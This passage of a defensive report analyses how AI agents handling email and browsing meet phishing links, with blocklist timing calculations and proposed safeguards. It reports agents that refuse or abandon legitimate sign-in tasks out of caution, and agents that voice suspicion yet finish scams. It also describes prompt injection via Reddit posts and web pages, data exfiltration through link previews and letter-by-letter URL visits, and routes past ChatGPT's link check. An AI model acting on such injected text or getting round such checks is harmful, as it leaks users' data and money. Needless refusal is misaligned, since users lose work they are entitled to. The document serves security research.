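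Agents also tend to click through pages that block their task. In one test, Ukani and colleagues hid a product's price until the agent accepted or rejected cookies. Claude Computer Use, ChatGPT Agent, Nova Act and Browser Use all accepted, although rejecting would have worked just as well. These agents might well treat a phishing warning more carefully than a cookie notice, but a "continue" link on a warning page offers the same kind of shortcut.

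A fetch tool would return the warning's text and possibly the destination's address. If it included the address, that address would then be in the conversation, so the model could presumably request the phishing page directly, even with Anthropic's fetch tool.

If the agent's browser has a working blocklist lookup, the browser will check the destination when the agent clicks "continue". The shortening service's warning therefore matters most when the service knows about a phishing page that the browser's blocklist has missed, because nothing else would stop the agent.

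Developers could avoid leaving this decision to the model. The researchers who measured t.co and other shortening services wrote programs that automatically recognised blocked links, and an agent's software could do the same for the most popular services. The software could then treat the warning page as a block and remove the link to continue before the model sees the page.

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends enforcing safety rules in general with ordinary code, because injected text can change a model's behavior but not the code. For a link on the blocklist, the software would block the visit, give the model the reason, and prevent the agent's other tools from reaching the same destination.

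Browsers let people override phishing warnings because blocklists occasionally contain mistakes. An agent does not need this ability because it can show the user the full destination address when a block looks wrong and let the user decide whether to open it.

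## How an agent's visit differs from a human click

A blocklist can't stop an agent from opening a link that nobody has listed yet, however well the lookup and warning work. Dana clicked fifteen minutes after the email arrived. An agent watching the same inbox might have opened the link within seconds, though it could also have checked where the link led first, which few people would do.

### Timing

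People act quickly once they open a message. KnowBe4's *Verizon*, a summary of the phone company's phishing data, gives a median of 21 seconds from opening an email to clicking its link, and another 28 seconds to entering data. But people may not open the email for hours. *The Anatomy of Deception* (2023), a study of one large campaign, found that victims mostly responded during working hours and early in the week. A blocklist's maintainers might therefore have all weekend to add a link that a phisher sends on Friday night.

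An agent can remove that wait. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, and Microsoft offers business customers agents that react to a new email without user input. According to Zapier, such a ChatGPT task can run up to 30 times an hour.

An agent that starts when an email arrives does not necessarily open the links in it. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, every new email could start a ChatGPT run, but the writer asked only for alerts and draft replies, and the article doesn't mention ChatGPT opening any links. Nobody seems to have measured how soon inbox agents open links when their instructions allow it.

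Human victims of mass phishing arrive over many hours. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest and colleagues found that anti-phishing organisations detected a page, on average, nearly nine hours after its first victim's visit. By then the page had received more than 60 percent of its victims. Browser warnings helped many of the rest. Pages were less than half as effective two hours after detection, and at most a tenth as effective after about seven hours. An agent that opens links as soon as they arrive would usually visit before the warnings appear.

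The exception is an agent that receives the email late in a campaign, because the blocklist's chance of including the link depends on how long the link has circulated, not on how long the email has been in one inbox.

### More links and different knowledge of the sender

*Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated phishing campaign among more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom only 7.22 percent clicked and 16.81 percent reported the email. An agent told to deal with everything in an inbox might open links in messages that its user would have deleted unread.

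Agents also find links on their own. A team at the University of Washington gives the example of an agent that plans a holiday by opening tabs to research routes and restaurants, then makes the reservations. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues point out in *Mind the Web* (2025) that such agents pass everything on a page to the model, including comments and advertisements that a person might skip.

Suppose Dana opens 20 links a day, her agent opens 200, and one link in 10,000 is malicious (these numbers are invented). Dana would open a malicious link about every 500 days and the agent about every 50. If a blocklist stopped the same share of these visits for both, the agent would still reach ten times as many malicious pages as Dana.

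Dana may know that the IT department never sends this sort of email, or she can ask a colleague. An agent has only the information its user and developer give it access to, though those records could be better than Dana's memory. Microsoft (2024) describes an agent that reacts to an email by looking up the sender's details and earlier messages. This could expose a stranger posing as the IT department, but probably not a phisher who had taken over a colleague's real mailbox, because the address and history would be genuine.

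### Trust in links found on popular sites

An agent may also trust a link because of the site it appears on. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this at Columbia University with an early version of Anthropic's Computer Use. They built a website for a fictional luxury refrigerator, with a form for credit card details. They posted a link to the site on Reddit, along with text telling the agent to go there to complete the user's request.

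The agent gave away the card number and address in all ten trials when it started from the Reddit post, but in none of ten when the researchers gave it the website's URL directly. Similar posts led the agent to download and run an unknown program in ten of ten trials, and to email the user's contacts asking for money or card details in another ten of ten. The simplest posts, with no images and hardly any justification, worked best.

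Li and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted the link because it came from an established platform. That may be right, but the Reddit post contained an instruction as well as a link, and the direct test apparently left the post out. The instruction alone could explain the difference. Putting the same post on an unknown forum would show how much Reddit's reputation contributed. With only ten trials, a perfect score is also consistent with any true success rate above about 70 percent. Current agents may behave differently.

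Results from Shapira and colleagues suggest that wording matters a lot. The researchers disguised instructions as help with the user's task, such as a note saying that a more complete analysis was available on another site. Their attacks succeeded 80 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the type, and worked on agents including OpenAI's Operator. They did not compare popular sites with obscure ones, so they can't settle the question about trust either.

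In the Reddit attack, no blocklist operator would list Reddit, and the post itself asks for no card details, which helps it avoid Reddit's moderators. The blocklist therefore has to catch the linked site, which may be too new to be listed. Li and colleagues recommend that developers instead use lists of trusted domains and check that redirects don't lead away from them.

### What a visit alone can cause

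For a person, loading a phishing page is usually harmless. Dana, for example, lost nothing until she typed her password. Franziska Roesner, one of the University of Washington researchers, says browser security has improved so much since the 1990s that people "can safely visit just about any website".

An agent can be compromised as soon as the model reads the page, because any injected instructions are then part of its input. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. Its researchers built a page with hidden instructions and a login link for an attacker-controlled account. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own.

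The open sessions described earlier add to the danger. The University of Washington team tested seven AI browsers and found that four, including Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini, gave malicious pages possible ways around the rule that keeps one site from reading another's data. The team carried out a full attack on only one of the four, ChatGPT Atlas.

A visit can also affect what an agent does later. Many agents keep notes from the pages they read, and the same team found that some of them mixed information from different sites. An agent might ignore a page's instruction while reading it, then obey it days later because its notes no longer show where the instruction came from.

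Older kinds of attack could also return. Trail of Bits notes that many AI browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, so a malicious page could exploit a flaw that Chrome has already repaired.

### Where agents have the advantage

Checking every address in a redirect chain is routine work for software. A person could do it with a preview tool but would have to repeat it for every link.

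Software can also query several blocklists at once, but this helps less when the lists catch many of the same sites, as must have happened with the four tools that Kaur and colleagues tested in October 2026. Together, the tools caught 27.5 percent of the new scam sites. They would have caught about 52 percent if they had missed sites independently of one another.

Perhaps the biggest advantage of software is that it applies a rule the same way every time. People are hard to train. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for one. That group clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the group without training. Questionnaire answers suggested that the page made some people feel the company was protecting them.

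A developer can add a rule to an agent once, and the agent will apply it as strictly to the thousandth email as to the first. But copies of an agent share weaknesses, so an email that fools Dana's agent would probably fool every other copy with the same settings, while an email that fools Dana herself may not fool her colleagues.

### The chance that a blocklist stops a visit

A blocklist stops an agent only if several things all go right, so their chances multiply. For a visit to a phishing page at time *t*, counted from the link's first appearance, the chance is:

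r × c × F(t) × w

- *r* is the chance that the agent's software looks up the right address, meaning the one the blocklist contains or will contain.
- *c* is the blocklist's coverage.
- *F(t)* is the share of eventually listed links that are already on the list at time *t*.
- *w* is the chance that the warning stops the agent.

The tests in the previous section suggest that *r* and *w* are well below 1 for many agents. Setting both to 1 shows the most protection the list itself could provide.

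For coverage and delay, this example uses the Safe Browsing figures from *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains*. They date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are an illustration, not an estimate of today's risk. The calculation also assumes exponential listing times, which means that in each period as long as the median delay, the operator adds half of the links that it has yet to list but eventually will. If the median is *m*, then:

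F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

For a phishing site on the phisher's own domain, coverage was 74.2 percent and the median delay was 51 minutes. One minute after the link appears, *F(t)* is 1 − 2^(−1/51), or 0.0135. Multiplying by the coverage, 0.742, gives 0.010, so the blocklist would stop about 1 percent of visits made at that time.

| Age of the link when the agent opens it | Phisher's own domain (74.2% coverage, 51-minute median) | Free website host (18.4% coverage, 6-hour median) |
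|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1% | 0.04% |
| 15 minutes | 14% | 0.5% |
| 1 hour | 41% | 2% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 7% |
| 24 hours | 74% | 17% |

If Dana's link led to an average site on a phisher's own domain, her browser would have had a 14 percent chance of stopping her at fifteen minutes. The chance would have been 1 percent for an agent that opened the link after one minute and 71 percent for a colleague who got to the email four hours later.

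The exponential assumption is only roughly right. In the study, Safe Browsing had listed nearly 60 percent of self-hosted sites after three hours, while the formula gives 68 percent. For free hosts, the study found 11 percent and the formula gives 5 percent. The study's figures are also inconsistent, with 83 percent of self-hosted sites listed within a day but only 74.2 percent within a week. These discrepancies don't change the main result that the list offers very little protection in the first minute.

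Lower values of *r* or *w* reduce every figure in the table proportionally. If the agent heeds half its warnings, the four-hour figure falls from 71 to 36 percent. If its software also looks up the right address only half the time, the figure falls to 18 percent, and with no lookup, it is zero. A local copy of the list that is half an hour old lowers the one-hour figure from 41 to 25 percent.

However, if an agent opens links after one minute, protection would rise to only 1 percent even if every lookup worked and the agent obeyed every warning. Its developer would improve protection far more by making it wait longer before opening links.

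The risk also grows with the number of malicious links. If a blocklist stops each visit with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* malicious links gets through is 1 − p^n. With *p* at 71 percent, that is 29 percent for one link, just over 80 percent for five and about 97 percent for ten. This assumes the blocklist catches or misses each link independently. Links from the same campaign often lead to the same page, so a blocklist operator may list them together, in which case the real risk from ten such links would be lower.

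### The value of waiting

In the example, increasing the wait from one minute to four hours raises the chance of a block from 1 to 71 percent for a page on a phisher's own domain. Waiting a full day adds only three percentage points. For pages on free hosts, the chance after four hours is just 7 percent, because the blocklist never adds most of them.

Waiting also gives hosting companies time to remove the page, which protects even an agent that checks no blocklist. In the same study, hosts removed 77.5 percent of self-hosted phishing sites in a median of 3 hours and 47 minutes, so nearly 40 percent of all the self-hosted sites were gone by then. Free website builders removed 29.4 percent of the phishing sites they hosted, in a median of almost ten hours. The researchers had reported the pages to the hosts, so pages that nobody reports probably last longer.

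Delaying every link would cause problems. A password-reset link may expire within minutes, and a user who wants an agent to handle mail promptly won't want it to put everything off for hours. A developer could delay only links from unknown senders, or links to domains the user has never visited, and let the agent do other work in the meantime. The software would have to look up each delayed link again just before opening it, because the result from when the email arrived would be four hours old.

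### Links made for a single target

A phisher might write only to Dana, with a short link and a login page that nobody else receives. The studies of coverage and delay provide little evidence about such attacks, because the figures in the example come from public posts on Twitter and Facebook, and *Sunrise to Sunset* covers only mass phishing. What follows is therefore based on reasoning rather than research findings.

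Only Dana or her agent could report the link, and spam filters would not see other copies of the email. The blocklist might catch almost no such links, which would make waiting nearly useless. If it eventually caught 2 percent of them with the same 51-minute median, it would stop 1.9 percent of visits delayed by four hours.

A blocklist is more likely to help if the phisher makes a separate short link for each recipient but points all the links to the same page. Other recipients can then report the page, and an agent that checks every address in the redirect chain would benefit from their reports. Even a page made only for Dana could turn up in a scan of new domains, or Chrome's own checks could flag it when her agent opened it.

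Some indirect evidence suggests that widely distributed scams reach blocklists sooner. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* reports a median of 1.4 days from registration to detection for domains imitating the US Postal Service, against 440.4 days for those imitating Microsoft. Delivery scams probably reach more people, who then report them. But Facebook was the most imitated brand and its median was 52.5 days, so the number of recipients can't be the whole explanation.

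Phishing attacks tailored to individuals may also become more common. DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, argues that AI tools now research targets for phishers.

### Whether lists lose reports when agents replace people

If agents rather than people read suspicious emails, blocklists might lose some of the reports they depend on. This is also an inference, since nobody seems to have measured it.

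Employees can report phishing quickly. Lain and colleagues found that about 10 percent of reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. They estimate that if a phisher emailed 100 people at a company, 8 to 25 would report it. At those rates, the company would receive roughly one or two reports in the first five minutes. If agents handled 90 of the 100 inboxes and reported nothing, it would receive only one or two reports that early across ten such campaigns.

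People can't report phishing emails they never see. TechRadar's writer looked at Gmail only three times during the afternoon of the test, each time because ChatGPT had sent an alert. A phishing email that ChatGPT considered unimportant would have stayed unread, so it wouldn't have harmed the writer, but the writer couldn't have reported it to the blocklists either.

Slower reporting would also hurt everyone else who relies on the list. If the loss of reports raised the median delay in the example from 51 to 102 minutes, the chance of a block after four hours would fall from 71 to 60 percent, even with the same coverage.

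The loss may be small, because blocklist operators also find many pages that nobody has reported. Agents could also become better reporters than people, since a developer could have an agent report every suspicious link it finds. According to Verizon figures cited by KnowBe4, only 20 percent of people who didn't click in a phishing email reported it, and only 11 percent of those who clicked did.

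Those reports would need checking. Employees in the study by Lain and colleagues were correct about 68 percent of the time, and an automatic filter left the IT department only about 1.5 emails a day to examine. Agents could send far more reports than people do, and some community blocklists publish reports without verifying them. Without a similar filter, a legitimate site could end up on a blocklist because many copies of an agent made the same mistake.

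## Whether the model can spot what the list misses

A blocklist would have given almost no protection to an agent that opened Dana's link at 9:11, but the model controlling the agent might still have detected the fraud. It could have read the email and not opened the link, or opened the link and then refused to type a password into the copied login page. Stopping at the email is safer because the model then never reads any instructions injected into the page.

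### The words in an address

In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether to accept disguised web addresses. They took the addresses of real malicious sites from public lists and added misleading words to the parts that a site's owner can choose freely. Some words described the site as something harmless, such as a popular food delivery service, and others copied the name of a well-known website. The set has 61,845 addresses for ten everyday settings, such as parcel tracking and job search.

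The share each model accepted ranged from 32.9 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 99.9 percent for Mixtral-8x7b, even though the models' instructions mentioned possible attacks.

These figures probably overstate the danger for a current agent. The newest model tested seems to be a DeepSeek version from September 2025, and several date from 2023 or earlier. When a model accepted 10 percent or fewer of the addresses in one setting, the researchers also rewrote the disguises to make them work better. Before the rewriting, GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted only about 14 percent. The prompts also presented the links as legitimate. The one for parcel tracking called the address "the official tracking page", so a model may have relied on that description more than on the address.

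Kong and colleagues then trained a small filter, URLGuard, to check addresses before an agent opens them. They built it by training Llama 2 on 280 labelled examples, half of them harmless. Llama 2 accepted about 98 percent of the malicious addresses before this training, and URLGuard accepted about 17 percent, though the rate was 61 percent in the music setting and 70 percent in the weather setting. The results cover only malicious addresses, so they don't show how many harmless ones URLGuard would block.

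None of this has much bearing on short links, because the random characters in a typical short link contain no misleading words for a model or filter to detect. Some services let the creator choose the ending, which can then include misleading words. If the agent's software follows the redirect chain first, the model can at least judge the destination's address.

Models can also raise false alarms. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) found that models flagged 33 percent of harmless URLs as phishing when shown the URLs without the emails they came from.

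*FraudSMSWalker* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a case closer to short links. It hides the web addresses in scam text messages from the model, which could otherwise rely on a visible domain's reputation. The model has to compare the message's claims with what the page asks the user to do.

### The email around the link

The rest of the email gives a model more evidence. Litvak's main experiment measured how much a model's judgement depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before it reads any messages. Eleven models each judged 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, under ten system prompts. The table shows the averages for four of the prompts.

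| System prompt | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The security prompt stopped nearly all of the phishing emails, but it also stopped more than half of the legitimate ones. Some models were very sensitive to the prompt's wording. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1 percent of phishing emails with one prompt and 97 percent with another.

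Litvak got better results by telling the models to compare the sender's domain with the domain in the link. GPT-4o-mini then caught 93.7 percent of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8 percent of the legitimate ones. But the two domains matched in 98.4 percent of those legitimate emails, which is unusual for ordinary mail. In another 100 harmless emails, the links led to a domain other than the sender's, as links to shared documents or video meetings often do. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 percent of these and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89 percent.

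A Bitly or TinyURL link almost never matches the sender's domain, so a model with this instruction would probably reject most short links, even though most are harmless. A phisher can also pass this check by registering one domain and using it for both the sender's address and the link. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1 percent of such emails. When Litvak retested ten of the hardest, the models invented reassuring backgrounds for domains they had no information about, and GPT-4o-mini described one attacker's domain as "established".

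In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested newer models. They began with phishing emails from public collections, many from the 2000s, and all six agents handled every one safely. The models may have seen some of these old emails in training.

The researchers then had a program repeatedly revise the instructions for writing phishing emails, keeping the changes that worked better against a particular agent. The emails had to stay realistic and could not contain injected instructions. On a scale from 0 (safest) to 1 (worst), Qwen3.7-Plus rose from 0.12 to 0.95 after the revisions. Kimi-K2.5, Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 also did much worse, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed. Sonnet 5 caught every phishing email, including those tuned to the other five agents.

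Tan and colleagues also produced a general set of writing instructions and tried it on nine more agents. Four of them caught fewer than 10 percent of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45 percent. The researchers recorded the action each agent chose but did not let the agent carry it out, and they did not test any defences.

The most effective emails presented the request as part of work already under way. Emails that relied on authority or urgency were easier to catch, and when the researchers switched to that style, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every one. The email to Dana, a warning from the IT department about a nearly full mailbox, is in that style. A calm note from a supposed colleague about a document they had already discussed would probably be more dangerous.

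A smaller test had a similar result. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes four simulated attacks on an email agent that the security company built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. It-daily's *Susceptible to phishing attacks* reports that the company ran the agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with both ordinary and strict security instructions.

The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys* reports that the agent caught fake gift card links and malicious apps that asked for access to the account. But it gave cloud-service credentials and the records of 247 customers to an attacker who posed as a colleague. TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* adds that the models granted access when a request felt urgent, which doesn't fit Tan and colleagues' finding that urgency reveals phishing.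 Four simulations are too few to explain the difference. A blocklist can't help with this kind of fraud if the agent can hand over the data by replying.

### Recognising a phishing page

A model that has opened the page can compare its content with its address. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) tested models on each page's address, code and screenshot. GPT detected 93.86 percent of phishing sites, wrongly flagged 2.88 percent of harmless sites and was unsure about another 22.22 percent of harmless sites. Gemini detected 90.47 percent of phishing sites and wrongly flagged 6.17 percent of harmless ones.

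Even a 2.88 percent false-alarm rate would be high for a busy agent. At the invented rates used earlier, an agent that opens 200 links a day would reach a phishing page about every 50 days but flag nearly six harmless pages every day. Safe Browsing raises far fewer false alarms, so software can reasonably block every page on its list, but blocking every page that a model finds suspicious would make the agent very annoying to use.

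These models only had to label pages. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would also abandon a task. The researchers built working copies of 363 scam websites and gave each agent an ordinary task there, such as buying something or booking a rental. Every site showed a sign of fraud before the final step. In separate runs, the researchers asked the same models whether each site was legitimate or a scam.

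| Model | Completed the scam during a task | Recognised the scam when asked | Called a legitimate site a scam when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% |

These results, from November 2026, seem to be the most recent of their kind. Most of the models tested are their makers' faster, cheaper ones, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of the most capable models from late 2026.

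The agents were much better at protecting passwords than money. They went ahead with 28 percent of the scams that asked for a payment, but with an average of only 7 percent of the credential phishing scams, the category that includes Dana's case.

A good copy of a webmail page could still be harder for the model to spot than the sites in this test. Wu and colleagues made sure that every site showed its sign of fraud, and added the sign themselves on about half of them. On Dana's page, the only sign might be the address. Hiding the address in *ScamWorld* raised the share of successful scams by only about 2 percentage points, but that may be because the sites contained so many other clues.

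### Suspicion without refusal

The table shows that agents often completed scams that the same models could identify. Jason Meller of the password manager company 1Password made the same point in Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, saying that every leading model can identify a phishing page when asked.

In 220 of the 492 runs in which a scam succeeded (45 percent), the agent mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent questioned a deposit to a private individual and then paid it. Agents that explained why they went ahead despite their doubts mostly cited the user's request, as if a user who asked them to book a rental had also approved whatever terms the website added.

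In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) found the same gap with personal data. For their benchmark, Scammer4U, they gave four agents a wallet, a password and a US Social Security number, then sent them to 91 scam sites the researchers had built. The sites were highly effective at getting critical personal data from the agents, and the weakness persisted despite several kinds of defence.

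The agents in *ScamWorld* rarely gave away credentials once they were suspicious. After raising a concern, they went ahead in 3 of 360 runs that involved credentials, card details or wallet access, compared with 328 of 1,433 that involved payments.

A developer could have the software pause the agent whenever the model expresses suspicion. The software would need access to the model's reasoning, because in 164 of the 220 runs the agent's concern appeared there but not in its messages. The pause would also have to come quickly, because the agents that fell for a scam took a median of two actions between first seeing the main sign of fraud and completing the final step.

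Reminders also help. When the user's request included a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams, the share of successful scams fell by 24 percentage points across three models, and the completion rate on legitimate sites fell by 3 points. 1Password reports an even larger effect from a 1,200-word security guide, which reduced critical failures in its own benchmark from 65 to 2. Without the guide, the models' safety scores ranged from 35 to 92 percent, and every model had at least one critical failure.

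Caution can have much larger drawbacks than that. In Ahmed and colleagues' inbox tasks, a cautiously worded request kept leaks to 3.1 percent or less for the five commercial models, but those models completed at most 4.2 percent of the legitimate tasks. When the user asked for a sign-in, supplying the service's official domain and telling the model to compare it with the link worked better. Five of the seven models then leaked less and completed more legitimate sign-ins.

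Agents that avoid a phishing page rarely finish the task another way. Ahmed and colleagues tested cases in which the user needed to sign in and the agent could find the correct address in its records or an earlier email. The best model, GPT-5-mini, signed in at the real site without leaking anything in 27.7 percent of these cases. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never reached the real site. An agent that gives up may leave the user to finish the task by hand, possibly through the same phishing link.

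### Pages written to fool a model

The scams in *ScamWorld* were designed for people, but in *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed pages to fool agents. They copied 80 ordinary web pages and added a pop-up that made signing in seem necessary to continue and linked to a fake login page. A program tried different wordings on test models and kept those that worked, without knowing what task the user would set.

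The researchers then gave agents 1,175 everyday tasks on these pages, such as finding or comparing information. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, they followed the link to the false login page in 93 percent of tasks and entered private information in 86 percent. The attack also succeeded an average of 79 percent of the time in three different agent programs running GPT-4o.

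Guo and colleagues also tried adding defences to the user's instructions and the system prompt, and using a separate check on the agent's actions. They report that these defences reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them, though they give no rates.

Older models partly explain the gap between 86 percent here and 7 percent for credential phishing in *ScamWorld*. But Tan and colleagues found a similar gap with the same models, which caught every old phishing email but missed many of the tuned ones. Good results on phishing aimed at people may therefore not last once phishers start testing their pages on agents.

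Some pages work without tuning. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* describes tests of twelve recent models on simple websites with no hidden text or injected instructions. The sites could still get private data from leading agents, even when the prompt prohibited sharing it.

### Whether the list and the model miss the same pages

How much a model's judgement adds to a blocklist depends on whether the model's errors are independent of the list's. If they are, the model is as likely to catch a phishing page the list missed as one that is on the list.

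Chrome initially missed 55.9 percent of the login-stealing sites in the October 2026 test by Kaur and colleagues. If a model stopped an agent on 80 percent of phishing pages (an invented figure) and its errors were independent of Chrome's, about 11 of every 100 sites would get past both. If the model stopped the agent on only half of the pages that Chrome missed, about 28 would.

An agent that opens links within a minute, before the list can help much, depends almost entirely on the model.

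Nobody seems to have measured whether the model's errors are independent of the blocklist's, and the existing tests are poorly suited to measuring it. Kong and colleagues and Litvak took their malicious addresses from public lists, and Wu and colleagues started from reported scams, so all three tested models on sites that someone had already found. Guardio's bank page is one of the few exceptions. Safe Browsing had not listed it, and Comet's model missed it too.

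Until someone runs a better test, the reason a page is missing from the list gives some idea of how likely the model is to spot it. The right-hand column of this table is mostly inference.

| Why the list misses the page | Likely effect on the model's judgement |
|---|---|
| The page is only minutes old | Little, because its content is the same as it will be after listing |
| Cloaking hides it from scanners | Little, if the agent's browser receives the same page as a human victim |
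| It is on a popular free website host | Harder to catch, because the familiar domain may reassure the model |
| The list has the destination but not the short link | Hard to judge before opening the link, easier once the destination is visible |
| The phisher wrote to only one person | Harder to catch, because a personal message can fit the recipient's real work |

Litvak's choice of test material supports the entry for free hosts. Litvak picked phishing pages on services such as Google Docs and GitHub Pages because models associate these services with legitimacy and simple blocklist matching has trouble with them. The same pages could therefore get past both the model and the blocklist.

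The model's judgement is probably most useful against a mass phishing page in its first few hours, before the blocklist includes it. It is a weaker backup against a carefully targeted message or a page on a trusted host. Researchers could check this by repeating Kaur and colleagues' test with an agent alongside Chrome and recording, for each new site, whether Chrome showed a warning and whether the agent entered its made-up password.

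## Safeguards that work on links nobody has reported

A page like the one behind Dana's link may get past both the blocklist and the model, so developers can add safeguards that don't depend on either. Some restrict which addresses an agent opens, and others reduce what the phisher gains if the agent opens a phishing page.

### Expanding the link on a separate machine

A separate program can find out where a short link leads before the agent opens it. It requests the short address, checks each new address against the blocklist before requesting it, and continues until it reaches a page that doesn't redirect. The program should run on a machine with no cookies, saved passwords or access to the user's files, so that a hostile page has nothing to steal. The program also needs a real browser to follow JavaScript redirects.

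Expanding a short link helps even when none of the addresses is on the blocklist. In Dana's case, the program would find that a link supposedly from the company's IT department leads to a new domain unrelated to the company. The program could hold any such link until the user has looked at it.

The program should give the model only the addresses, not the page's title or description. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that automatically previewed links, as many assistants do. They put a secret key in the model's input and asked it to summarise pages containing an instruction to send the key to an outside server. The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs (88 percent), and in 95 percent of successful attacks its reply to the user looked harmless. When the page's title contained a simple version of the instruction, the attack worked every time. Reaching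 the page through redirects made almost no difference.

The model was small and dated, and the conditions favoured the attacker, so a current agent would probably do better. But a preview meant as a safety check could still expose the model to injected text.

Requesting a link also has side effects. PromptArmor warns that when apps such as Slack and Telegram preview a link, they can leak data contained in its address, even if nobody clicks it. Dana's link contains none of her data, but the phisher could learn from the request that someone was handling her mail. Expanding a single-use link, such as one that confirms a subscription, might use it up.

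Cloaking is harder to deal with, because the phisher's server may redirect the expansion program and the agent to different pages. The software can prevent this by having the agent open the final address the program found instead of the short link, so if the program was sent to a harmless page, the agent goes to the same address.

The phisher could still show different visitors different content at the final address, or change the page after the check. Opening that address directly would also break some legitimate links, such as those that set a necessary cookie during a redirect. These are inferences from how redirects work, and a developer would need to test them on real links.

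### OpenAI's index of public addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI described a check that ignores a site's reputation. Before an agent opens an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in an index of public web pages found by a crawler. The crawler works like a search engine's and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

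The check is meant to prevent data leaks. If an injected instruction made the agent add Dana's private data to a URL, the crawler would almost certainly not have seen the result before. OpenAI says a match does not guarantee that the page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes a rule that OpenAI added after ZombieAgent, an attack that leaked data by adding one letter at a time to a web address. The rule let ChatGPT open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat. It should also stop many phishing links, because a link made for one email campaign is usually too new to be in such an index.

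The outcome for a short link therefore depends on where it has appeared:

| Short link | Result of the check on the short address |
|---|---|
| Minutes old and sent only by email, like Dana's | No match, so the agent does not open it automatically |
| The same link after Dana pastes the email into the chat | Probably allowed, because the user supplied it |
| In a public post that the crawler has recorded | Match, so the agent can open it automatically |

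The second row relies partly on Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's commentary. The researcher believes ChatGPT treats an address in the user's message as safe for that chat session. If so, Dana could remove the protection by including the email's link in a message asking whether the email is genuine.

OpenAI explains in its post how redirects defeat a list of trusted domains, but doesn't say whether its own check covers every address in a redirect chain. The commentary on the technical paper doesn't mention redirects.

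Suppose a phisher posts a short link publicly and the crawler records it. If the software checks every address, the agent can continue only if the index also contains the destination. A crawler that followed the link would probably have recorded the destination too, unless the phisher changed it later. If the software checks only the short link, the phisher could point it to a harmless page until the crawler had visited, then switch it to a fake login page.

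Tenable (2025) got past an earlier version of ChatGPT's link check with redirect links on bing.com, a domain that the check always allowed. If a phisher published a link in advance, though, blocklist scanners could find it too.

Some leaks remain possible. Embrace The Red describes an attacker with 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit. An injected instruction could make the agent visit them in an order that spells out a password, and every address would pass the check. The researcher suggests that the software refuse to open the same address twice in a session, or reuse its first copy of the page for a few minutes, so that repeated visits never reach the attacker's server.

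The main drawback is probably false alarms in email. Password-reset links, shared documents and newsletter links often have a unique address for each recipient, so a crawler will never have visited them. An agent that handles mail would either skip many legitimate links or ask the user about them.

Google and Anthropic restrict addresses in related ways. Parker explains that when the model writes an address, Chrome's agent can open it only if it is a known public one. That rule may not apply to a short link the agent clicks in an email, because the model did not write the address.

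Anthropic has restricted its fetch tool further since the version described earlier. According to Willison (2026), researchers tricked Claude into revealing a user's name, home city and employer through the addresses it opened, and Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links found in pages it had fetched. This change should also prevent the tool from following the "continue" link on a shortening service's warning page.

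### Lists of permitted sites

An allowlist, the opposite of a blocklist, lets the agent open only listed sites. This keeps out a new phishing domain even if nobody has reported it.

Lan and colleagues tested this in 30 runs with a list of four permitted domains. The agent tried to contact the attacker's server every time, and the software blocked every attempt. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content still let two thirds of the attacks succeed. But the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list, and they acknowledge that an attacker could instead use a redirect on a permitted site or break into one.

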